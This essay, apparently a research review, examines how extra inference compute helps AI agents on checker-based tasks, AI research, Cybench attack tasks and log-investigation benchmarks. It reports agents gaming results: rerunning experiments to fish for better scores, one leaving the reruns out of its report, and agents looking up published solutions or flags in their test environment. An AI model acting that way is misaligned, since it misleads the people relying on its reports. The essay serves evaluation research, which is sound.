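| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 93% |
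| 10 | 18% | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 50 | 64% | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 71% | 0.1% |

With ten tries, the checker's errors matter little, because the agent submits a right answer almost as often as it finds one. With a hundred tries, coverage is 87%, but the agent's success rate has levelled off at 29%, and it submits more wrong answers that the checker has approved. Improving the checker or the agent would help far more than adding tries. Cutting the checker's false acceptances from 5% to 0.5% would raise the limit from 29% to 80%. If 20% of the agent's candidates were right, the limit would be 83% even with the original checker.

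*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) established this limit for language models. It used two sets of programming problems, each with a short test suite and a much more thorough one. The short suite served as the checker, and the thorough one showed which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short suite but failed the thorough one. For several of these models, even unlimited tries could not match a single try by GPT-4o.

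When each wrong program that got through carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero, even with no penalty for the tries themselves. The best number can be small but above zero because tasks differ in difficulty. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 95% of the answers it accepts are right on an easy task where half the candidates are right, but only about 2% are right on a hard task where one candidate in a thousand is. After a few tries the agent has an answer to the easy task, so almost everything the checker accepts later comes from the hard one, and most of it is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical problems, where human experts more often found an answer to be wrong if the model had needed more attempts before the checker accepted it.

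An agent whose checker rejects every right answer could use any amount of compute and never learn that it had succeeded. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models wrote to check agents' work, and in one batch 68 to 75 of 222 programs, depending on the condition, rejected everything they were given. Stroebl and colleagues had doubted that a checker that rejects every right answer would come up in practice, and they worried less about checkers that reject right answers, since an agent can try again.

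AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Iyengar reports that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A majority vote among judges lowers precision whenever it increases the ratio of false acceptances to correct ones. Real AI judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA, so a developer has to measure the effect on a labelled sample before relying on a vote.

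The same arithmetic applies to the benchmark scores above. On Humanity's Last Exam, the automatic judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the recheck, so false acceptances can add at most about half a point to the ten-attempt score. The HealthBench judge is much noisier. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored answers more than 0.2 too high 17% of the time and more than 0.2 too low 18% of the time. Symmetric errors cancel in an average, but a best-of-ten score keeps the highest result, so it mostly includes errors that raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel because they are symmetric therefore doesn't hold for best-of-ten scores, and part of HealthBench's 28-point gain from parallel attempts is probably noise.

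### Good tests and a flat curve

SWE-Bench Pro looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis. The agent can run code, and in half the runs it also learned whether its change was correct, yet nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points.

This is partly because evaluators already use about 16 million tokens on the software benchmarks, and the gains come before that point. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. Resubmission produced 90% of its benefit within three or four submissions.

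TerminalBench's usual budget is also large, but its curve was still climbing. The difference lies in how the runs ended. With verdicts, 69% of SWE-Bench Pro runs succeeded, 31% stopped because the model kept submitting equivalent changes, and 0.3% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 13% ran out of tokens. Nearly all the unsuccessful SWE-Bench Pro agents had been told that they had failed and had tokens left, but had run out of different things to try. In the formula at the start of this section, *A* was 1 and *g* had fallen almost to zero.

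### Longer reasoning with nothing new to look at

When an agent spends its extra compute on reasoning alone, it has only its own judgement to go on, with no response from the environment, and some models get worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Standard arithmetic benchmarks did not show the effect, so they built five tasks to elicit it. Their results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to produce the effect.

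Later work suggests that training can remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studies models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for wasteful reasoning raised peak accuracy to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

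Vision is a different limit, one where extra reasoning neither helps nor hurts much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly four times in a row. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

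Perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers in the study. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. A model that sees four mugs where there are five can spend its whole budget reasoning correctly about the wrong number. Repeated tries don't help the best models much either. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try and gets at least one of four tries right on 97.9%, so even a perfect method of choosing among the four answers would add only 0.1 percentage points. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also finds consistent weaknesses.

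The contrast is sharper for some models than for others. Across all question types, Gemini 4 Neon did as well at low effort as at its highest setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 points at low effort. Even a little reasoning can help a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort achieved 78% of that improvement. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools. An agent that could enlarge part of a picture would be collecting new evidence, which reasoning alone cannot do, so its scores might change quite differently with effort.

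### Expensive feedback and missing ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an October 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, describes a task with plenty of feedback. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. The agents could train a model, measure its score, change the method and train again. Epoch AI compared their best methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

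Adjusted for the extra training time its method needed, Sol's gain was 15% of the human method's, and it seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Most of this compute went into experiments rather than the models' own reasoning. Researchers get feedback from experiments, but here thousands of dollars' worth of them was not enough.

The agents also knowingly ran into the imperfect-checker problem. Training scores vary by chance, so an agent that repeats the same experiment and keeps the best score will appear to improve. Both models used extra compute to rerun nearly identical experiments, which raised their scores without improving their methods. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's report didn't mention the reruns.

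Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on text describing the human method, but neither matched it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

Automated research works much better on some other problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each experiment took about 30 minutes on one chip and was scored on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark that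 the agents had not used, so the gains were not just lucky scores.

Both projects gave agents a number to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents could run quick experiments and combine many known techniques, and they had to beat the result of a day's work. Epoch AI's agents had to match a published discovery. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they fit the idea that feedback helps an agent search among options it can already think of, and does much less to help it think of the one it is missing.

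### Necessary, sufficient or neither

An outside verdict isn't necessary for extra compute to help, since models gained 11.4 points on FrontierMath without one. It isn't sufficient either, because models that had one on SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing. Even a score for every experiment, which is feedback in the broader sense, wasn't enough for Epoch AI's agents.

One way to use extra compute is to make more attempts and submit one of them, which helps only if the agent has some way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Without such a signal, the agent chooses at random and its expected accuracy stays the same. The signal can be weak, such as a vote or the model's opinion of its own work, but its error rate then limits accuracy regardless of the compute budget.

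Extra compute can help a longer single attempt even without feedback. A job that takes a million tokens will fail at half a million, whether or not anything confirms the result. Extra compute can also help an agent investigating a question, as long as it brings in new evidence, because an agent that reads more documents may find the fact it needs without any signal that it is on the right track. When more compute doesn't improve an investigating agent's results, a lack of feedback is only one possible cause. The agent may equally have misread a record it had, or never thought of the right place to look.

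## Attack and investigation compared at equal budgets

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested one agent setup on both attack tasks and an investigation exercise. They priced every run in dollars and capped most runs at $2.10. They conclude that attack performance improves with more inference compute, while investigation "does not scale in the same way". They think investigation depends more on tool discipline, finding the right telemetry and selective enrichment. Enrichment means adding outside information, such as a domain's ownership history, and a selective agent pays for it only when it could change the answer.

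They attribute the difference to how the agents spend the extra money. An attacking agent typically uses it to explore for longer, run more commands and recover from false starts. An investigating agent often spends it on more searches after overlooking the relevant field or skipping a check.

### The two sets of tasks

Kassianik and colleagues took their attack tasks from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), using 39 of its 40 CTFs. The CTFs come from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The first human team to solve each task took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In one task, the agent receives the source code of a website that asks for one-time passwords. One file gives away the username and password, and another has a bug that lets the agent get past the one-time password check. The agent's copy of the code contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to break into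 the running site to get the real one. When *Cybench* came out, the best models solved only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less.

The investigation exercise is version 1 of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. Splunk's *Announcing the 2026 National Higher Education Boss of the SOC (BOTS) Winner* (2026) describes BOTS as a capture-the-flag competition for defenders. Version 1 covers two incidents, a website defacement by a group called Po1s0n1vy and a Cerber ransomware infection. The study used 31 questions with short, definite answers. A question might ask which internet address an attack came from. The agent could pay for web searches as well as domain records.

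Each BOTS question is worth a set number of points, for a total of 10,300, and agents lose points for using hints. Each model attempted every question three times, for 93 runs, and its score is the average share of points earned. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 133 points to hints and 500 to wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 lost 205 to hints and 1,750 to wrong answers. Each model also had 117 Cybench runs, which were scored as pass or fail.

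BOTS is therefore only partly a test of work without feedback. Every question has a known answer, and a run could still earn points if a later attempt succeeded. Analysts in a real SOC seldom have either advantage.

### Lifting a cap of 80 cents

The table shows how much each model gained when Kassianik and colleagues lifted the $0.80 cap from their replayed runs. The brackets give 95% intervals, which the researchers calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random and measuring the gain each time.

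| Model | Attack score, capped → full | Gain in points | Investigation score, capped → full | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
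| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

Opus and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit the claim well, but the other two models gained more on investigation than on attack. Kassianik and colleagues attribute v4 Pro's zero on attack to the $0.75 cap on its original run. That leaves three models with a usable attack result, and one of them goes against the claim.

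GPT-5.5 had little left to gain on attack, because it had already solved 91.5% of the tasks for under 80 cents. Opus was in the same position on investigation, with 91.3% of the points. A fairer comparison divides each gain by the points that were still available:

$$h = \frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{0.80}}{100 - S_{0.80}}$$

Here *S* is the score in percent, with either the full budget or the $0.80 cap. On attack, for example, Opus failed 52 of its 117 runs under the cap, and 22 of those (42%) succeeded with the full budget.

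| Model | Share of available points gained, attack | Share of available points gained, investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | not measurable | 15% |

The contrast between attack and investigation is much weaker when gains are measured as shares of the available points. For the three models with a usable attack result, the average gain is 10.6 points on attack and 3.2 on investigation, a ratio of more than three to one. As shares, the averages are 38% and 19%, or two to one. Most of the remaining difference comes from DeepSeek v4 Flash, without which the averages are 36% and 28%.

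Even these shares are rough, because there are so few questions. Opus's gain on investigation is about 270 of the 10,300 points, less than an average question is worth. Dividing the interval for that gain by the same 8.7 available percentage points gives a share anywhere from zero to about 80%. The calculation also assumes that all missing points are equally attainable, which they may not be.

The range of budgets is also narrow. Going from $0.80 to $2.10 is less than one and a half doublings, and both amounts are much less than the roughly $10 AISI spent on an average attack attempt. Equal dollars also don't mean equal computation, because providers charge very different prices. On BOTS, the DeepSeek models used about ten times as many tokens as Opus. Comparing each model with itself across budgets avoids this problem.

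### Buying evidence

Investigation costs in the replay include paid tools as well as tokens. One ownership-history lookup costs $1.29, more than the $0.80 cap. Any run that bought one therefore lost all its points in the replay, however little the model had reasoned. Some of the gains on investigation may come from one useful purchase and have little to do with inference compute.

This makes the gains of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro weaker evidence against the study's claim. The gains would support the argument for selective enrichment if they came from a few well-chosen lookups, but would show that investigation benefits from compute if they came from longer searches through the logs. Separate replays, one capping only tokens and the other capping only purchases, would help distinguish these explanations. Kassianik and colleagues plotted BOTS scores against token spending alone, but the gains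 in the table are measured against the combined cost.

DeepSeek v4 Flash lost no points under the cap, so every run in which it earned points must have cost less than 80 cents. It therefore never earned points in a run where it bought an ownership history.

### Doubling the budget of one model

When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap on BOTS from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval of −4.9 to +6.9 points for the difference. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 82.8% to 81.7%. The researchers write in the main text that the additional budget "did not buy a meaningful defensive improvement", but in an appendix they call the comparison inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is the correct description, because the interval is wide enough to include a gain as large as GPT-5.5's.

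The larger problem is that the agent didn't use the extra money. Its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, or from 47 to 42 cents per run. Doubling the cap made no difference to most runs, because at most 20 of the 93 runs under the lower cap, and probably far fewer, can have reached $2.10. Twenty-one such runs would have cost more than the $43.50 total.

The 250-message limit, by contrast, ended 14 runs under the higher cap, up from 8 under the lower one. It lowered the model's success rate by between zero and about 15 percentage points, depending on how many of those 14 runs would otherwise have succeeded.

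DeepSeek v4 Flash's behaviour on Cybench suggests that the message limit on BOTS could matter. Most models gained little on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving tasks after more than 800. The 250-message limit on BOTS allows only about 125 rounds of calling a tool and reading the result. An agent can make several calls in one round, but the limit still makes such long runs unlikely. The model therefore had little chance to show whether long runs would help it investigate as they had helped it attack.

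Raising the dollar cap did not help DeepSeek v4 Flash, but that is only weak evidence about what would happen if the agent did more work. A better test would also raise the message limit and encourage the agent to keep working.

In another comparison in the study, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort cost 14% more than the standard version and scored 81.4%, compared with 81.0%. This is consistent with the idea that longer reasoning can't replace missing evidence, but the increase in spending was small and both scores have intervals more than 25 points wide.

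### Fewer searches and higher scores

The case for tool discipline comes mainly from comparing different models. Opus had the highest investigation score and made 603 tool calls in its 93 runs, about 6.5 per run. GPT-5.5 made 1,481 calls and cost almost twice as much as Opus. DeepSeek v4 Pro made 3,363 calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash had the lowest score of the four and made 4,450 calls under the lower cap and 4,938 under the higher one.

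The order was different on Cybench, where GPT-5.5 came first and DeepSeek v4 Flash beat Opus by 12 points (interval 1.7 to 23.1). Long, repeated attempts let a cheap model overtake a more expensive one on attack tasks, but the models that searched most on investigation tasks did worst.

This doesn't show that searching less improves an investigation. Claude Fable 5 made 309 calls, about half as many as Opus, but scored lower, at 88.4%. A more capable model may both need fewer searches and give better answers. An agent that has misunderstood the incident may keep searching because it cannot find what it expects, in which case the failure causes the extra searches. To show that disciplined searching itself matters, researchers would have to change how one model searches and keep everything else the same.

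Opus's 12.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. With only 31 questions, the interval runs from 0.9 to 27.4 points.

### Answering without the logs

An agent also needs few searches if its model learned the answer in training. Splunk released the BOTS v1 data in 2017, so the models' training data may well include text about it. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the questions again without any tools. In one version, the models received only the question. In the other, they also received the answers to the earlier questions it depended on, as the full agent did.

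| Model | Question only, no tools | Earlier answers supplied, no tools | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Only Opus and GPT-5.5 appear in both this control and the budget comparison. When given the earlier answers, each earned more than three quarters of its full score without opening a log. Points that a model can get from memory take almost no compute, so they raise its score at small budgets and leave less for a larger budget to add. Opus's curve on investigation may therefore be flat partly because the benchmark is old and public. The control does not include either DeepSeek model, so it is unclear whether the same applies to the test with the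 doubled cap.

A model that answers correctly without tools may have memorised the answer, but some answers may also be easy to guess from the question or from earlier answers. Kassianik and colleagues say that the control cannot identify the cause. The control still shows that the full score is a poor measure of how well these models search logs.

Fable 5 and Terra both scored below 20% from the question alone but around 90% with the tools, so they must have obtained most of their answers during the run. Fable 5 made about three tool calls per run. This is better evidence of tool discipline than Opus's result, because memory is a less likely explanation for the small number of searches. It is still not conclusive, since a model may also score badly without tools because it is reluctant to guess.

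The control cannot detect answers that an agent looked up on the web. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the realistic setting, and names internet access as a common cause. The BOTS agents could pay for web searches, so they could have looked for published solutions. Meyerovich, the founder of Graphistry, which sells AI tools for investigations, has also found that leading agents sometimes answer correctly "without ever touching the logs".

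### Starting in the middle of a case

Of the 31 questions, 23 depend on facts from earlier ones, and the agent receives those facts in its prompt. Question 118, for example, depends on question 116, which depends on 114, 108 and 101. An agent starting question 118 is told the answers to all four. If it had to find them itself and was right 90% of the time on each, it would have all four 66% of the time.

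In Meyerovich's more pessimistic version of this calculation, an agent that is right 70% of the time on each task of a ten-task investigation gets all ten right only about 3% of the time. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise tests follow-up work on a known case, not reconstructing an incident from the beginning.

The supplied facts may also make a larger budget look less useful, because much of the long work on which an agent could spend more tokens has already been done. A full investigation would give the agent more time to find further evidence and correct mistakes, but also more chances to build on a wrong conclusion. BOTS v1 in this form cannot show which effect is stronger. Even with the earlier facts, GPT-5.5 earned 79.5% of the points on the dependent questions, compared with 89.7% on the independent ones. For Opus, the difference was only about three percentage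 points.

### Shortcuts on the attack side

Cybench is also public, and agents take shortcuts there too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with web access on 23 of its tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, 78 of their 210 successful runs (37%) involved cheating. The agents searched for published solutions or looked for the flag in their own test environment. Opus passed 19 tasks, but only 8 without cheating. When the researchers told it to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating, so it evidently had the ability to solve them without the shortcuts it had taken earlier.

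Evaluators can prevent some of this, and Inspect Evals' *Cybench* documents a version that restricts which websites an agent can reach. Shortcuts can distort a budget curve in either direction. A quick search for the solution makes a hard task seem to need little compute, while a longer run gives an agent more chances to find the flag by accident.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) searched the records of agents' runs for evidence that the agents had carried out an attack. On Cybench, they found such evidence for only 62% of the flags that a typical model recovered. Models got some of the other flags without cheating. Across four benchmarks, human reviewers examined 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning, and judged that the model had worked out 115 of them and remembered 9.

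That study also shows how much the test setup matters. With a cap of $3 per attempt, the median model recovered the flag in 36% of Cybench runs. Five of the same six models scored between 44% and 94% in Kassianik and colleagues' setup, which had lower caps. Milner and colleagues used a planning agent that delegates to other agents, and the two studies differ in other ways, but the gap in scores is larger than any gain that Kassianik and colleagues measured above 80 cents.

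### Refusals and changes between runs

Some models did badly on attack because they refused the task, which a larger token budget does not fix. In its first Cybench test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra failed 39 runs through refusals and solved 77 of the remaining 78. Content filters stopped Fable 5 in every run. On BOTS, refusals were rare, and Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points despite refusals in 5 of its 93 runs.

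Kassianik and colleagues retested the GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Sol's attack score rose to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, while the smaller Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. All three models' investigation scores fell by 12 to 15 points. The researchers do not attribute these changes to verification alone, because the different test date and OpenAI's own systems may also have contributed.

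These shifts are larger than any effect of budget the study found on investigation, where the biggest gain was 6.9 points. Scores can move this much between tests less than two weeks apart, so comparing two separate runs could easily hide a real benefit from a larger budget or create a false one, a problem the replay comparisons do not have.

### How far the result goes

The study shows that Opus and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved many more attack tasks when they could spend more than 80 cents, and that a model's rank on attack is a poor guide to its rank on this investigation exercise. It only suggests that investigation inherently gains less from compute. Kassianik and colleagues are fairly cautious about this, and present their result as a lesson for designing evaluations rather than a judgment about agents in working SOCs. They have not yet tested the larger second and third versions of BOTS,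 which have 51 and 58 questions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between attack and investigation, but other work on BOTS supports the idea that method matters. According to a conference summary of Meyerovich's talk *Breaking BOTS* (2026), a plain Claude Opus 4.5 agent scored 56%, while an agent that investigated the whole incident before seeing any questions scored 100%. The summary is brief and partly written by AI, and Meyerovich's company sells such agents, so the exact figures are uncertain. The better method probably involved more work at the start. If so, and if the figures are right, extra compute can help when the agent spends it on understanding the incident.

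The speed at which agents solve BOTS also suggests that it may be too easy to show the value of a large budget. *Breaking BOTS* (2025), a talk announcement for the Chaos Computer Club's annual hacker congress, reports that agents solve most of a BOTS competition in under ten minutes, while people take a full day.

A harder log investigation gave a different result. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 29% with ten minutes to 48.6% with two hours, but GPT-6 Astra and one other model did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. The agents had to write an incident report and could see how much time they had left. If an agent tried to stop before using three quarters of its time, the harness prompted it to continue.

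## Where investigating agents lose evidence

An investigation can go wrong at several points, and a low score is not enough to identify which. The organisation's systems may never have recorded the event. If they did, the agent may have failed to retrieve the record, retrieved it without recognising what it meant, or understood it but left it out of the report.

Extra compute cannot recover a record that nobody kept. It lets an agent run more searches, which improves retrieval if the agent looks somewhere new. It might also improve recognition, through longer reasoning or a second reading of the same records. Reporting should need the least extra compute, because checking a draft against records the agent already has is a small task compared with finding them.

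### Counting the losses

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) measured most of these losses separately. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient intruder. The researchers built 56 simulated intrusions from published incident reports and mixed them with normal activity. Only about one in 1,600 of the 16.4 million log records comes from the attacks.

The agent starts with three alerts, only one of which belongs to the intrusion. It searches the logs with read-only tools and writes a report that must cite specific records for every attack action it claims. An action counts only if the cited records are enough to prove it. For instance, a file-creation record may give only a number for the program that made the file, and a second record links that number to the program's name. With complete logs, 70.1% of the provable actions take at least two records to prove.

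Each intrusion comes with up to seven versions of its logs. One is complete, one keeps only the records made on the computers themselves (endpoint logs), and one keeps only network records. The others shorten the retention period, sample the network records, hide the evidence of one chosen action, or delete an equal number of harmless records instead. The share of attack actions that an investigation proves is then a product of three ratios:

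$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{R}{N}\cdot\frac{O}{R}\cdot\frac{K}{O}$$

Of the *N* attack actions in the intrusion, the available logs could prove *R*, the records returned by the agent's searches could prove *O*, and the report's citations prove *K*. *R*/*N* depends only on the logs, and *O*/*R* measures retrieval. *K*/*O* combines recognition and reporting, because a record counts as retrieved once a search returns its identifier, whether or not the agent recognized it as evidence.

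Wang and colleagues describe in detail three investigations that lost evidence in different places. APT27 is a hacking group, and Spyder is a piece of malware.

| Investigation | *N* | *R* | *O* | *K* | *R*/*N* | *O*/*R* | *K*/*O* | *K*/*N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on APT27, complete logs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Spyder, network logs only | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 70% | 86% | 100% | 60% |
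| MiniMax-M3 on Spyder, complete logs | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 90% | 67% | 17% | 10% |

Sol and MiniMax-M3 both retrieved proof of six Spyder actions. Sol had poorer logs but cited everything it found, while MiniMax-M3 cited enough to prove only one.

The main study ran eleven models on ten of the intrusions. On average, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions and cited it for 25.0%. They missed the evidence for about 56% of the actions and found it but didn't cite it for another 19%.

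Stronger models incur a larger share of their losses after retrieval. MiniMax-M2, one of the weakest models tested, lost 82 of every 100 provable actions before retrieval and 14 after it. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, lost 25 before and 27 after. If Astra had cited everything it retrieved, its score would have risen from 48% to 76% with no extra searches.

The available logs limit how many actions an investigating agent can prove. It could prove at most 97.3% of the actions with complete logs, 85.3% with endpoint logs, and 37.3% with network logs. Keeping logs for a shorter time reduced the share to 65.3%.

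### The APT27 investigation

GPT-6 Astra's work on the APT27 intrusion is an example of a good investigation. The logs contain about 166,000 records, of which about 84 belong to the attack. Astra ran 22 operations: 14 searches, 7 lookups of individual records and one summary of the available sources.

Astra followed an alert about a web request to a later request for a page called error2.aspx. Server records showed that the web server's worker process had created that file. Astra then followed process numbers from parent to child and found three suspicious programs. One of them had opened an outbound connection, which Astra matched to an encrypted session in the network logs.

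Astra also avoided reading too much into the records. It treated a request to check a security certificate, which happened at about the same time, as ordinary traffic. It listed the method of the break-in and the content of the encrypted session as hypotheses, because the records could not establish either.

The searches returned proof of all 13 actions, but the report proved only 10. For one action, Astra put a necessary citation in the part of the report that describes programs and machines, where it did not count. For another, it cited a program's start and the loading of a code library but not the program's termination, which the scoring rule also required. It left out the third action, the later termination of the web server process. More searching could not have fixed any of these errors, but comparing the report with the search results might have.

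MiniMax-M3 lost the file-creation event at an earlier stage. With complete logs, it retrieved the necessary records by searching the server's activity. With endpoint logs only, it searched for web-access logs, which this version did not include, and never retrieved the necessary records, even though they were still available.

### Found but not cited

Some of these losses reflect strict scoring, but probably not many. When Wang and colleagues also counted citations elsewhere in the report, apart from hypotheses, coverage rose by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. (Coverage here means *K*/*R*, the share of provable actions that the report proves.)

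Truncated search results do not explain most of them either. An audit of MiniMax-M3's runs in one harness found 38 actions for which the model had retrieved evidence but not cited it adequately. For 25 of these, the saved search output contained the complete proof, but the report cited none of the relevant records in 13 cases and only some in 12. In the Spyder investigation, one search for a domain name returned 22 records that proved five actions, but the report proved none of them.

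Combining records is much harder than finding one. When a single record was enough to prove an action by the attackers, agents retrieved it 60% of the time and cited it 43% of the time. When the proof needed two records that had to fit together, they retrieved both 28% of the time and cited both 12% of the time. One action, in which the attackers used a compromised website to reach their victims, required four records. The models retrieved all four in all 55 cases, but only two reports cited them all.

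These figures measure whether a report contains the evidence, not whether its claims are true. One report described two connections 75 minutes apart as part of a pattern repeating every ten minutes. Another labeled an ordinary command typed on a computer as an attack on a server.

### What a second run adds

Wang and colleagues also compared agents' investigations of the same intrusion using complete logs and endpoint logs, counting only the 41 actions that both sets of logs could prove. Across eleven models, coverage fell from 27.5% with complete logs to 25.9% with endpoint logs. Of the 124 cases in which a report proved an action with complete logs, 44 (35.5%) were not proved with endpoint logs. Reports based on endpoint logs proved 37 other cases, which offset most of these losses in the coverage figure. In 32 of the 44 lost cases, the agent had not retrieved the evidence, and in the other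 12 it had retrieved the evidence but not cited it.

The missing network logs may not be the main reason cases lost their proof. Each comparison uses two separate runs, so chance plays a part. The version with a few harmless records deleted is close to a repeat of the original test, but 21 of 81 proved cases (26%) lost their proof in that version too. The two comparisons cover somewhat different intrusions, so the difference between 26% and 35.5% is only a rough guide to the effect of losing the network logs.

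Some models did seem to react to the change. With endpoint logs alone, MiniMax-M3's retrieval fell from 62.5% to 40.6% on 32 actions whose evidence was identical in both versions, while all five GPT models retrieved more. The GPT models may have improved because they had fewer records to distract them.

The near-repeat also gives a rough idea of what a second attempt is worth. It covers 35 actions and eleven models, or 385 cases:

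| | Complete logs | A few harmless records deleted | Either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved | 43.9% | 43.1% | 48.6% |
| Evidence cited | 21.0% | 18.2% | 23.6% |

Doubling the work this way would add about five points to retrieval and less than three to the final report, even with a perfect merge of the two reports. The gain is small because the two runs mostly missed the same actions. If they had missed actions independently, and every action had been equally easy to find, together they would have retrieved evidence for 68% of the actions. In one intrusion, a single record would have proved that a certain program had started, but none of the eleven models retrieved it from any version of the logs.

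### Tokens, searches and coverage

Models that used more tokens did not tend to find more evidence. The table is sorted by output tokens, the text that the model wrote, and omits three older MiniMax models whose results resemble MiniMax-M2's. The last column gives the median number of searches an agent made after it last retrieved proof of a new action, counting only runs that found some but not all of the evidence.

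| Model | Median output tokens | Median minutes | Retrieved | Cited | Searches after last find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 8,700 | 3.6 | 18.3% | 4.3% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9,800 | 8.2 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10,900 | 6.1 | 52.5% | 29.9% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16,400 | 8.3 | 57.9% | 41.4% | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19,500 | 10.0 | 49.6% | 27.7% | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19,600 | 14.6 | 70.1% | 42.1% | 14.5 |
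| MiniMax-M3 | 25,200 | 9.1 | 45.7% | 30.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 41,800 | 12.9 | 46.8% | 30.2% | 24 |

Astra wrote less than a quarter as much as DeepSeek v4 Pro but proved 60% more. The two models differ in ability as well as effort, so this comparison cannot show what Astra would find if it kept going.

Searching helps at first. With complete logs, running the searches supplied for the three alerts returned proof of 16.4% of the actions. By the end of their own investigations, MiniMax-M3 had proof of 59.0% and Astra had proof of 80.3%.

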